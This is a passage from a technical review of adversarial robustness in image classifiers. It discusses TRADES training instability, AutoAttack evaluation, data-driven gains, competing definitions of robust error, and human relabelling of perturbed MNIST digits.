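In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that TRADES sometimes produces models whose robustness PGD overestimates. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, changing only the random seed between runs. One run reached 53.63% natural accuracy, 24.41% under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another reached 55.93% and 28.72% on the first two measures, but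 only 10.42% under AutoAttack. Someone choosing between the two by PGD accuracy would have picked the second, which had about half the AutoAttack accuracy of the first.

How often this happens depends heavily on β. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. With a learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, they ran ten seeds at each of three batch sizes:

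- At β = 1, all 30 runs were unstable.
- At β = 3, all ten runs with batches of 128 images were unstable, seven of ten with batches of 256, and none with batches of 512.
- At β = 6, one run in 30 was unstable, with batches of 128.

A lower learning rate helped at β = 3 but not at β = 1. Lowering the rate during training didn't help at β = 1 either. Three such runs averaged 28.80% accuracy under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack. CIFAR-10 was less affected, with one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6.

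Li and colleagues trace the problem to the consistency term. A network can reduce this term by becoming stable throughout the ball, or by making the loss so bumpy that the ten-step search no longer finds perturbations that change the output much. In the unstable run they examined most closely, training accuracy on attacked images sometimes rose above accuracy on unaltered images, which shouldn't happen if the attack works. When the problem began, the gradient of the consistency term jumped while the cross-entropy gradient stayed fairly steady. This fits their explanation, though most of the detail comes from a single seed.

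Several checks can expose a false figure:

1. Run an attack that doesn't use gradients. PGD has more information about the network, so it should normally do at least as well. If it does much worse, its gradients are probably misleading.
2. Check whether PGD had finished. The first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, estimates how much further the loss could rise if the attack moved elsewhere in the ball. Suppose a pixel of brightness 100 may rise to 108, and the loss grows by 0.2 per brightness level. If the attack stopped at 108, the pixel contributes zero. If it stopped at 103, it contributes 5 × 0.2 = 1. High values mean that the attack didn't settle.
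3. Compare the gradient directions at different steps of the attack. If they keep changing, the attack is probably zigzagging over a bumpy surface.

For an attack that ends at the image x^k, with ℓ for the attacker's loss, the formula is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\left\langle x'-x^k,\ \nabla_x\ell(x^k)\right\rangle$$

*Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for automated robustness tests, screens models with the first two checks. Its limit for FOSC is 0.1. Its limit for the gap between attacks with and without gradients is 15 points, which is laxer than the 8 points of Li and colleagues.

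Li and colleagues based their remedy on seeing some unstable runs recover on their own after one unusually large update. After each pass through the training data, their program computes FOSC on validation images. If FOSC is too high, the program skips saving that version of the network and adds random noise to the images in the next ten batches, which causes a large update. On seeds that had been unstable, this raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in stable runs. Natural accuracy fell from 54.24% to 52.90%.

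They conclude that nobody should fully trust unmodified TRADES as a baseline for problems with many classes. That seems too strong for β = 6, where instability was rare. The 2019 CIFAR-10 model with β = 6 was only 3.5 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under the 20-step PGD attack. The warning matters more for small β. Zhang and colleagues measured their whole sweep with PGD, so the robustness gains at its lower end, which came with little loss of accuracy, most need a second test.

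### What AutoAttack adds, and where it fails

AutoAttack has become the standard test because it builds in such a check and leaves few settings to the tester. An image counts as robust only if all four of its attacks fail:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy with a step size that adjusts itself, so a badly chosen step can't make the model look good.
- APGD-DLR does the same with a loss that doesn't change when the network scales all its logits up or down.
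- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

On the unstable CIFAR-100 model, the two versions of APGD reduced accuracy to 19.24% and 18.85%, and Square Attack reduced it to 12.15%. The full set of four attacks reduced it to 10.42%.

RobustBench, the leaderboard behind Bunzel's comparison, tests models with AutoAttack but ranks them by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. The record cited in the background section, Bunzel's 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model, is an AutoAttack figure. That model, MeanSparse, takes an existing robust network and adds an operation that removes small variations in its internal features. An attack that replaced this operation with a smoother one when computing gradients reduced accuracy to 73.10%, below the 73.71%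 of the network without the addition, so the apparent gain was false. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the better attack, below the 42.66% of the network it builds on.

Unusual defences therefore need an attack designed for them. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outsiders to submit such attacks, especially when AutoAttack raises a warning.

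### Why too little data makes the trade-off worse

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute part of the loss of accuracy to a shortage of data. They found that the gap in natural error between adversarial and standard training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. They also point out that a conflict between accuracy and robustness can't fully explain the loss if people don't notice the perturbations, since a person is then both accurate and robust.

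Their simplest example is a model that multiplies three input numbers by three weights and adds the results. Many sets of weights fit a small training set, and training picks the set with the smallest weights. Suppose the first two true weights are 1 and 0. A single training point (0, 0, 1) fixes the third weight and leaves the other two at 0, so only the first is wrong. Adding the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1, changes the first two weights to ½ and ½, the smallest that fit. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is wrong.

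Suppose the input numbers are independent with mean zero, and the first has variance 1 and the second has variance 10. The average squared error rises from 1 to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 10 = 2.75. Adding a correct example made the model worse because there were too few other examples to undo the side effect. Enough data in every direction would determine all three weights and remove the error.

A fall in natural accuracy therefore does not prove that the perturbations change the right answer. More data can help show whether they do. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues, from the same year, that the trade-off remains even with unlimited data if the perturbations are large enough to change the right answer.

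Robust self-training, the method that Carmon and colleagues used with TRADES, makes up for the shortage by adding unlabelled images, with labels predicted by an ordinary classifier. Because that classifier is accurate on unaltered images, its labels train the robust network to give accurate answers on many more inputs, while the loss on altered copies keeps the network's output stable. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, this method never increases natural error and brings robust error down to the same level as natural error. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so they also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 and a 20-step attack.

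| Training, CIFAR-10, 2020 | Unlabelled images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training on labels | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Consistency term alone on the extra images | yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Self-training with adversarial training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

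Self-training raised natural and robust accuracy for both methods. Using the same images with only the consistency term helped little and slightly lowered natural accuracy, so the guessed labels matter. The best natural accuracy among the robust models is still 3.4 points below standard training. The robust figures are also somewhat too high. RobustBench lists the Carmon et al. model, which has the same natural accuracy as the last row, at 59.53% under AutoAttack.

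The trade-off also depends on the perturbation set. When Raghunathan and colleagues let the adversary rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its size, robust training without extra images improved natural accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Self-training raised natural accuracy to 95.8% and robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%.

### Generated images and the current records

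Suitable real unlabelled images can be hard to find, so researchers now generate images instead. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into realistic images. They specified the class of each image, so every image had a label, and trained classifiers on these images with the TRADES loss. They set β to 5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 6 for SVHN and 8 for a smaller version of ImageNet.

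Better images improved both natural and robust accuracy, even when the number of images stayed the same. With one million images from an older generator, an earlier model had 87.33% natural and 60.73% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues used the same architecture, almost the same training and one million images from a newer generator, and got 91.43% and 63.96%. Their best model, which used a larger network, 50 million images and longer training, reached 93.25% and 70.69%.

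In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a still larger network with 300 million generated images, again using the TRADES loss with β = 5. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results that RobustBench lists for these models, all under AutoAttack.

| Model | Year | Extra images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.69% | 59.53% |
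| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Both accuracies rose at every step, which no choice of β achieved in the 2019 sweep. Changing β moves a model along the trade-off curve, while better data and larger networks improve the trade-off itself. The later models have both, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

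The 2024 model was still first on CIFAR-10 in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. The 2023 model by Wang and colleagues still holds the record on CIFAR-100, with 75.22% natural and 42.66% robust accuracy. Both models use a TRADES loss. On ImageNet, where the usual limit is only 4/255, Bunzel's 30 robust models average 73.12% natural and 46.69% robust accuracy. Robust models average 8.52 points less natural accuracy on ImageNet than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, and 17.47 points less on CIFAR-100.

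Scaling up current methods is unlikely to improve robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 much further. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and extrapolated from their results. They estimate that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, which is about what people achieve on the same attacked images. They also estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best model.

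### Changes to the consistency term

Another approach is to keep the data and change the consistency term itself. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that the KL divergence has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler terms. Write o and p for the logits and probabilities on the unaltered image, and o′ and p′ for those on the altered copy:

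$$\frac14\sum_{j,k}p_jp_k\big[(o_j-o_k)-(o'_j-o'_k)\big]^2-\sum_j p_j\ln p'_j$$

The squared term compares the logit differences between pairs of classes, and its gradient changes only the output on the unaltered image. The other term is a cross-entropy, and its gradient changes only the output on the altered copy. The weights p stay fixed in both terms.

Those weights are a problem when the network is wrong. If it mistakes a cat for a dog, the squared term concentrates on pairs that include "dog". Cui and colleagues replace the weights with ones based on the network's average output for the image's true class, and flatten them so that a few pairs don't dominate. The researchers also let the squared term change both outputs. Unlike the original consistency term, the new one needs a label.

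On CIFAR-100 without generated images, the ordinary KL divergence gave 62.87% natural and 30.29% robust accuracy. Letting the squared term change both outputs barely changed the results (62.69% and 30.42%). Flattening the weights gave 64.15% and 31.70%, and using class averages gave 65.76% and 31.91%. *RegMix* (2025) also makes the divergence symmetric, but in Cui and colleagues' experiments most of the benefit came from the weights.

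The benefit is smaller with plenty of data. Cui and colleagues changed only the consistency term in Wang and colleagues' training setup. With 50 million generated images on CIFAR-100, natural accuracy rose from 72.58% to 73.65% and robust accuracy from 38.83% to 39.37%. On CIFAR-10, with 20 million, robust accuracy rose by 0.44 points and natural accuracy fell by 0.28, which looks more like a small move along the trade-off curve than a better curve.

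*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the divergence to create the attack instead. Its search maximises the cross-entropy on the altered copy plus the KL divergence between the two outputs, so the attack disturbs the whole output as well as the top label.

In *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation*, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2024) add a term to the TRADES loss. They noticed that as β rises from 1 to 6, images of the same class group together less well in the network's internal features. Their method trains an ordinary network alongside the robust one and penalises the robust network when its images have different neighbours than they do in the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, TRADES with β = 6 had 56.50% natural and 30.93% robust accuracy, and the extra term raised these to 65.28% and 33.97%.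 The robust figures come from a 20-step PGD attack, so they are probably somewhat too high.

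## State what counts as the right answer after a perturbation

Better data and larger networks raised natural and robust accuracy together, so part of the conflict between them comes from imperfect training. Whether any conflict would remain with unlimited data and a perfect model depends on which answer counts as right for an altered input. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that there is no universally agreed definition of robust error.

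### Three definitions of robust error

Suppose a routing program receives a map on which one customer is 200 metres further east than before. The right plan is the best one for the original map if someone mistyped the address, but the best one for the new map if the customer has moved. The program receives the same map in both cases, so the map alone doesn't determine which plan is right.

Write c(x) for the right answer at x, f(x) for the model's answer and B(x) for the perturbation set around x. Robust error can then mean any of the following:

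$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{orig}}&=\Pr[\exists\,x'\in B(x):\ f(x')\ne c(x)]\\
R_{\text{pres}}&=\Pr[\exists\,x'\in B(x):\ c(x')=c(x)\ \text{and}\ f(x')\ne c(x)]\\
R_{\text{new}}&=\Pr[\exists\,x'\in B(x):\ f(x')\ne c(x')]
\end{aligned}$$

The original-label error, R_orig, is the robust error of the previous sections. It suits the mistyped address, where the aim is to recover the answer for x from a corrupted copy. The new-answer error, R_new, suits the customer who has moved. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody recommend R_new as the default in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), because it counts an altered input only when the model's answer is wrong for that input.

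The label-preserving error, R_pres, excludes alterations that change the right answer. It follows *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018), except that the paper leaves out inputs the model already gets wrong without an alteration. The formula above includes those inputs so that the three figures are comparable.

If the right answer is the same throughout B(x), all three errors are equal. Otherwise, R_pres is never larger than the other two, because every perturbation that counts toward R_pres also counts toward both of them.

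### An example where the definitions disagree

In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the input is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They divide this range into an even number of intervals of length ε, labeled −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on. The adversary may move the input by up to ε. A perfect classifier, which always gives the interval's label, has a natural error of 0, while a constant classifier, which always answers +1, has a natural error of ½.

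Under R_orig, the right answer after a perturbation is the **original label**. The adversary can move any input into a neighbouring interval, apart from isolated points with probability zero. The perfect classifier correctly changes its answer there, which R_orig counts as a mistake, so its error is 1. The constant classifier never changes its answer, so it is wrong only on the half of the inputs with label −1. No classifier can do better than ½, because each x in a −1 interval can be paired with x + ε in the next interval, which has the opposite label. The adversary can move both to the point halfway between them, where any answer is wrong for one of the two.

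If every permitted x′ has the same label as x, the perfect classifier gives the same answer at both and its error is 0. The constant classifier is right on all +1 inputs and their permitted alterations, but it is wrong on the −1 inputs even without an alteration, so its error is ½.

If the right answer is the true label at the perturbed input x′, the perfect classifier has an error of 0 because it is right at every x′. The constant classifier, which always predicts +1, has an error of 1 because the adversary can always reach an interval where the true label is −1.

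| Definition | Perfect classifier | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original label | 1 | ½ |
| Label-preserving alterations only | 0 | ½ |
| New answer | 0 | 1 |

The constant classifier has a lower robust error than the perfect classifier only when the right answer is defined as the original label. Zhang and colleagues note that, in this case, the TRADES solution approaches the perfect classifier as β falls towards zero and the constant one as β grows without limit. With either of the other definitions, the perfect classifier has both the lowest natural error and the lowest robust error, so there is no trade-off.

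Some researchers compare f(x′) with f(x) without checking either against the right answer. Diochnos and colleagues call this measure prediction change. In the example, it is 1 for the perfect classifier and 0 for the constant one. The consistency term in TRADES is a continuous version of it. High stability is useful only if the model is already mostly right. According to *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), making a model with less than 50% accuracy more robust lowers its accuracy on perturbed inputs.

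The measures can also diverge for a model that isn't constant. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs made of random bits, where the right answer is "yes" if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks two bits, while the learned rule checks those two and 18 others. On average, ten of the 20 bits are 0, so an adversary needs about ten flips to change the model's answer. But the adversary never needs more than three flips to reach an input that the model gets wrong. It sets the two relevant bits to 1, which makes "yes" the right answer, and if necessary sets one of the other 18 to 0, so that the model still answers "no". The model appears stable because it almost always answers "no", but it is wrong on a quarter of all inputs.

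### A conflict built on predictive but fragile features

Tsipras and colleagues give an example in which accuracy and robustness conflict even without tightly packed classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of d further features is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any one of these features is almost useless for predicting y. But averaging them all cuts the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average has the same sign as y more than 99% of the time.

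An adversary who may shift every feature by 0.06 can move the means of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average now has the wrong sign more than 99% of the time. The same shift barely affects x₁, which is always close to +1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with natural accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 95%, this bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% natural accuracy has at most 76%.

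These figures come from the inputs where x₁ and the weak features disagree:

1. Without an attack, x₁ is wrong on 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy gets at most one percentage point of these wrong. So when x₁ conflicts with the weak features, it follows the weak features at least four times in five.
2. The attack creates the same conflict in the 95% of inputs where x₁ is right. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four times in five, and this time they are misleading.
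3. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of that 95%, which is 19%. Making some of its natural errors elsewhere would only lower this figure.

The theorem applies to classifiers of any complexity and with any amount of data. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues showed that, among linear classifiers, adversarial training finds one like this, while ordinary training finds one with over 99% natural accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. They saw a similar pattern on MNIST, where linear classifiers gained natural accuracy and lost robustness as they used more weakly predictive pixels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still presents this kind of construction as the standard theorem on the trade-off.

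In the theorem, the right answer is the original label y, because the loss compares the output at x + δ with y. After the attack, the weak features typically favour −y by about e¹⁸ (66 million) to 1, while x₁ favours y by only 19 to 1. A Bayes-optimal classifier given only the altered input therefore outputs −y. If that output defines the right answer, the attack has changed the right answer, and a model that follows the weak features is correct.

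One can object that y was fixed before the attack. Suppose x₁ is the shape of an animal and the weak features are faint patterns in its fur. Changing the patterns doesn't turn a cat into a dog, even if the new patterns are more common on dogs in ordinary photographs. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people naturally ignore some brittle features, which might be why networks beat people on certain benchmarks. So one has to decide whose judgement determines c, as well as choose a definition.

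### Proofs that remove the conflict

Suggala and colleagues make this judgement explicit with a base classifier g, whose answers count as right. For photographs, g would be human vision. Their adversarial risk, R_adv, is the share of inputs on which f agrees with g until an alteration changes f's answer but not g's. Theorem 1 in their paper assumes that g is Bayes-optimal and that the model can be any function at all (strictly, any measurable one). Every classifier that minimises

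$$R_{\text{nat}}(f)+w\,R_{\text{adv}}(f)$$

is then Bayes-optimal, for any weight w of zero or more.

The classifier g has the lowest possible natural error, and its adversarial risk is zero because the adversary may not use alterations that change g's answer. It therefore minimises both terms, so any other classifier that minimises their sum must match it on both. Suggala and colleagues extend the result to the logistic loss, provided that each label's probability stays at least a fixed distance from one half.

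They note that if g isn't Bayes-optimal, different classifiers minimize the two terms. For example, in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, suppose g is a person who uses only x₁. This person is wrong on 5% of inputs, but the attack never changes their answer. A classifier that relies on the weak features has almost no natural error, but the attack fools it on about 95% of inputs. With w = 1, the total is about 0.05 for the person and 0.95 for the classifier that uses the weak features, so the less accurate of the two has the lower total. The two papers are consistent, because the conflict between the terms disappears only if the person and the Bayes-optimal classifier agree.

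R_adv also has a gap: it is zero for a constant classifier. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, close it with a second penalty. They study graphs such as a set of scientific papers linked by citations, where a model predicts the topic of each paper and an adversary adds or removes links. People can't easily tell by looking at a large graph whether such a change has altered the right answer. Gosch and colleagues therefore define two opposite failures, both starting from an input that the model gets right:

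- In an adversarial example, the right answer stays the same and the model's answer changes.
- In an over-robust example, the right answer changes and the model's answer stays the same.

With two labels, a model that is right at x can be wrong at x′ in only two ways. It can change its output when the correct label stays the same (an adversarial example), or keep its output when the correct label changes (an over-robust example). The constant classifier in the alternating-label example has no adversarial examples, but every input it gets right has an over-robust one. Gosch and colleagues found over-robustness in all the graph networks they tested.

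Their Theorem 2 adds the over-robust risk, R_over, to the objective:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal H}\ R_{\text{nat}}(f)+w\left(w_1R_{\text{adv}}(f)+w_2R_{\text{over}}(f)\right)$$

Every minimiser of the objective is Bayes-optimal if the reference classifier is Bayes-optimal and the set of available models, H, contains a Bayes-optimal classifier. The theorem covers classifying one new node added to a graph whose other labels are all known. The objective has to include the natural error because both failures start from a right answer, so a model that is always wrong would have neither.

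Routing needs no human judge, because the map itself determines which tours are shortest. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, score every altered instance against its own solution:

$$R_{\text{adv},G}(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\tilde x\in G(x,Y)}\ell\big(f(\tilde x),\,h(\tilde x,x,Y)\big)\right]$$

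Y is a solution of the original instance x, G(x, Y) is the perturbation set, and h returns a solution of the altered instance x̃. This requires a sound perturbation model, meaning one that only allows alterations for which the new right answer is provably known. An exact solver could find the new answers, but it would take too long on large instances. Geisler and colleagues instead restrict the alterations so that the new solution follows from the old one. For example, they add a city only where the new best tour is provably the old one with that city inserted between two neighbours.

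A perfect solver then has an adversarial risk of zero, because soundness guarantees that its output is always compared with a right answer. Any solver with zero risk is right on every altered instance. If the perturbation set includes the unaltered instance, that solver is right on ordinary instances too, so the most robust solver is also the most accurate.

Geisler and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no problems, such as whether a map has a tour no longer than a given length. They assume that the right answer is deterministic, that the loss treats all optimal solutions alike, that the model is expressive enough to reach zero error, and that there is enough computation to train it.

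### What happens when the model can't be perfect

The most demanding assumption in all three proofs is that the model can represent the perfect solution. Gosch and colleagues leave open whether common graph networks can. The assumption is even harder to meet for routing, because the computation in a typical neural solver grows only polynomially with the number of cities, and no known polynomial-time method solves every map. A solver that must make some mistakes may have to trade accuracy on ordinary maps for accuracy on altered ones.

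Limited models can create a conflict in classification too. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes a result by Nakkiran for a problem where no linear classifier can have both low natural error and low robust error. Nakkiran attributed this to the classifiers' simplicity rather than to robust training itself.

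Even a small error rate can make a model fragile under the new-answer definition. Diochnos and colleagues proved this for inputs of n random bits. If a model is wrong on 1% of inputs, an adversary who may flip about 1.17√n bits can reach a mistake from half of all inputs. For 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips. With twice as many flips, the adversary can reach a mistake from 99% of inputs. This happens because, in a space with so many dimensions, most points lie fairly close to any region that contains 1% of them. The proof doesn't cover photographs, which are far from random bits.

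Ordinary training can fail to produce a robust model even when accuracy and robustness don't conflict. Suggala and colleagues give an example in which some input features are always zero in the data. Gradient descent never changes the random starting weights on these features, because they have no effect on the training loss. An adversary can then give all these features small non-zero values. The trained classifier makes no avoidable errors on ordinary inputs, yet the attack succeeds on at least 95% of them. A robust classifier with the same natural accuracy exists, but the ordinary loss is the same for both.

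### How much accuracy the original label costs

Most training methods for images keep the original label after a perturbation, and Suggala and colleagues give an exact condition for when this reduces accuracy. If some Bayes-optimal classifier almost never changes its answer within ε of an input, minimising natural error plus weighted adversarial risk still gives a Bayes-optimal classifier. If no Bayes-optimal classifier is this stable, a large enough weight on robustness makes every minimiser less accurate than a Bayes-optimal classifier.

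Suggala and colleagues tested the condition on points in two squares separated by a gap of width 2, with 30% of the labels in each square deliberately wrong. A boundary in the middle of the gap is a distance of 1 from each square. For perturbations up to ε = 1, linear classifiers trained on 100,000 points kept the lowest possible error, 30%. Beyond that, the error could rise, but only when the weight on robustness was large. They considered it unclear whether photographs meet the condition at the usual perturbation limits.

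When there is no margin, the loss of accuracy can still be small. Morris and colleagues studied two-class problems in which the model can be any function and has unlimited data. They showed that the decision boundary of the best robust classifier is within a constant times ε of the Bayes-optimal boundary if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. An earlier bound was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, that factor is 0.9985, which makes the earlier bound practically useless, while √ε is 0.1.

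The new bounds require the gap between the two label probabilities to grow steadily with distance from the boundary, and in the smooth case the constant grows in proportion to d. With finite data, the theorem requires more than ε^(−1.5d) examples, which is more than 10¹⁵ when d = 10 and ε = 0.1. The bounds also don't help with the alternating-label example, where the labels switch abruptly and the intervals are only as wide as the perturbation.

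Another way to keep the original label as the right answer is to shrink the perturbation set where classes are close together. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) requires a model's output to stay constant around x only as far as the output of a suitable Bayes-optimal classifier does. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) similarly looks for the most robust classifier that is as accurate as the Bayes-optimal one. Both remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, but the size of each perturbation set depends on the unknown Bayes-optimal classifier, so it has to be estimated from data.

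### From invariance to equivariance

Pang and colleagues propose changing the target instead. Ordinary robust training aims for local invariance: the output at x′ should match the true label probabilities at x. Under local equivariance, the output at x′ should match the true probabilities at x′, and so change when they change. They call the resulting measure SCORE, for self-consistent robust error:

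$$R_{\text{SCORE}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)\right]$$

Here p_d is the true distribution over labels and p_θ is the network's output. The ordinary version has p_d(· | x) in the first position. Altering the cat photograph changes its true probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. For the altered photograph, a network that outputs the new true probabilities has a divergence of 0.21 under the ordinary version and zero under SCORE. A network that still outputs the original probabilities has a divergence of zero under the ordinary version and 0.23 under SCORE.

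SCORE is therefore the new-answer error with probabilities in place of single labels, and a network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere minimises it. The difficulty is that nobody knows the true probabilities for an altered photograph. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate how they change with the input, but the estimates were too noisy to train on. They then bounded SCORE instead. If a distance metric D replaces the KL divergence and R_ord is the ordinary robust loss,

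$$|R_{\text{ord}}-C|\ \le\ R_{\text{SCORE}}\ \le\ R_{\text{ord}}+C,\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x'\in B(x)}D\big(p_d(\cdot\mid x),\,p_d(\cdot\mid x')\big)\right]$$

C measures how much the true probabilities change within the perturbation set. When C is small, reducing the ordinary loss also reduces SCORE. But if training drives the ordinary loss to zero, both bounds equal C, so SCORE is exactly C. In a one-dimensional experiment where C was about 0.12, SCORE fell until the ordinary loss reached roughly that value, then rose as the ordinary loss kept falling. Pang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why stopping adversarial training early often gives better models.

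The bounds give little information when the right answer changes often. In the alternating-label example, let D be 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones, which makes C equal to 1. The bounds then place SCORE between 0 and 2 for the perfect classifier and between ½ and 1½ for the constant one. The true values are 0 and 1 respectively, but we can't tell from the bounds alone which classifier is better.

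For photographs, Pang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence in existing training losses with the squared difference between probabilities. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and β = 6, this raised the natural accuracy of TRADES from 81.47% to 83.50% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.44%. The gain is useful, but the new loss still penalises any difference between the outputs on the original and the altered copy, so the experiment is better evidence for squared error as a training loss than for equivariance.

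Their evaluation also keeps the original label. They argue that the probabilities may change within the ball while the most probable label stays the same, so the usual robustness tests remain valid. Assuming that the most probable label stays the same is often reasonable for photographs under small perturbations. They also accept that a trade-off can persist when training data are limited.

In routing, a perturbation can change the top answer, but the new one is sometimes known. The objective of Geisler and colleagues has the same form as SCORE, but uses the known solution in place of the unknown probabilities. We can therefore train a solver on this objective directly, without bounds that depend on C.

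## Measure how often the perturbations change the answer

Keeping the original label after a perturbation does little harm if the right answer seldom changes, and a lot if it changes often. It is possible to measure this before training anything. With c(x) for the right answer at x and B(x) for its perturbation set, the number to estimate is the share of inputs whose right answer an adversary can change:

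$$V=\Pr[\exists\,x'\in B(x):\ c(x')\ne c(x)]$$

If V is zero, all three definitions of robust error agree. Otherwise, a perfect model's robust error on the usual benchmarks equals V, because those benchmarks count every change of answer as a mistake.

One altered input with a new right answer is enough to count x. Failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, so a search only gives a lower bound on V. The available tests need different things and have different blind spots:

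| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human relabelling | People, and a program that searches for answer-changing alterations | Alterations that the search didn't find |
| Relabelling by other models | Models that stay accurate on altered inputs | Mistakes that the models share |
| Distance between classes | A labelled dataset | Inputs outside the dataset that people would label differently |
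| Known data source | The exact probabilities that generated the data | Features of real data that the artificial source lacks |

### Human relabelling

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested handwritten digits from MNIST. Their program looked for small changes that would turn one digit into another in the eyes of a person:

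1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and choose a different digit as the target, say a 3.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images of 3s, and pick the result that is closest to the 8.
3. Move every pixel of the 8 towards that image, by at most ε.

A second version limited the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. It grouped the pixels that differed between the two images into clusters and kept only the clusters needed to make the new digit. The successful alterations changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

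Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators chose the same new label. All evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so carelessness can't explain the results.

| Alteration | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels, automated | 55% |
| ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
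| ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At ε = 0.4, the person with the image editor changed more than twice as many digits as the program did. The automated figure was therefore far below the true V, and the hand-made one may also be too low.

These figures cast doubt on some of the best robustness results on MNIST. If an adversary can change the correct answer for at least 21% of the digits at ε = 0.3, a perfect model has a robust accuracy of at most 79% under the original labels. The TRADES model had a robust accuracy of 92.46% at the same limit, probably because it keeps its original answer on many digits that have turned into other digits. The 21% comes from only 100 digits, but the difference is larger than sampling error would explain.

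Tramèr and colleagues measured this over-robustness on a certified model, which is mathematically proven to give the original label to at least 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered by 0.4, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-made digits it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but the label it guarantees is often wrong for the altered digit. A model that always gave the original label would agree with people equally often, since people had kept that label, or agreed on no new one, for 63% of the program's digits and 12% of the hand-made ones.

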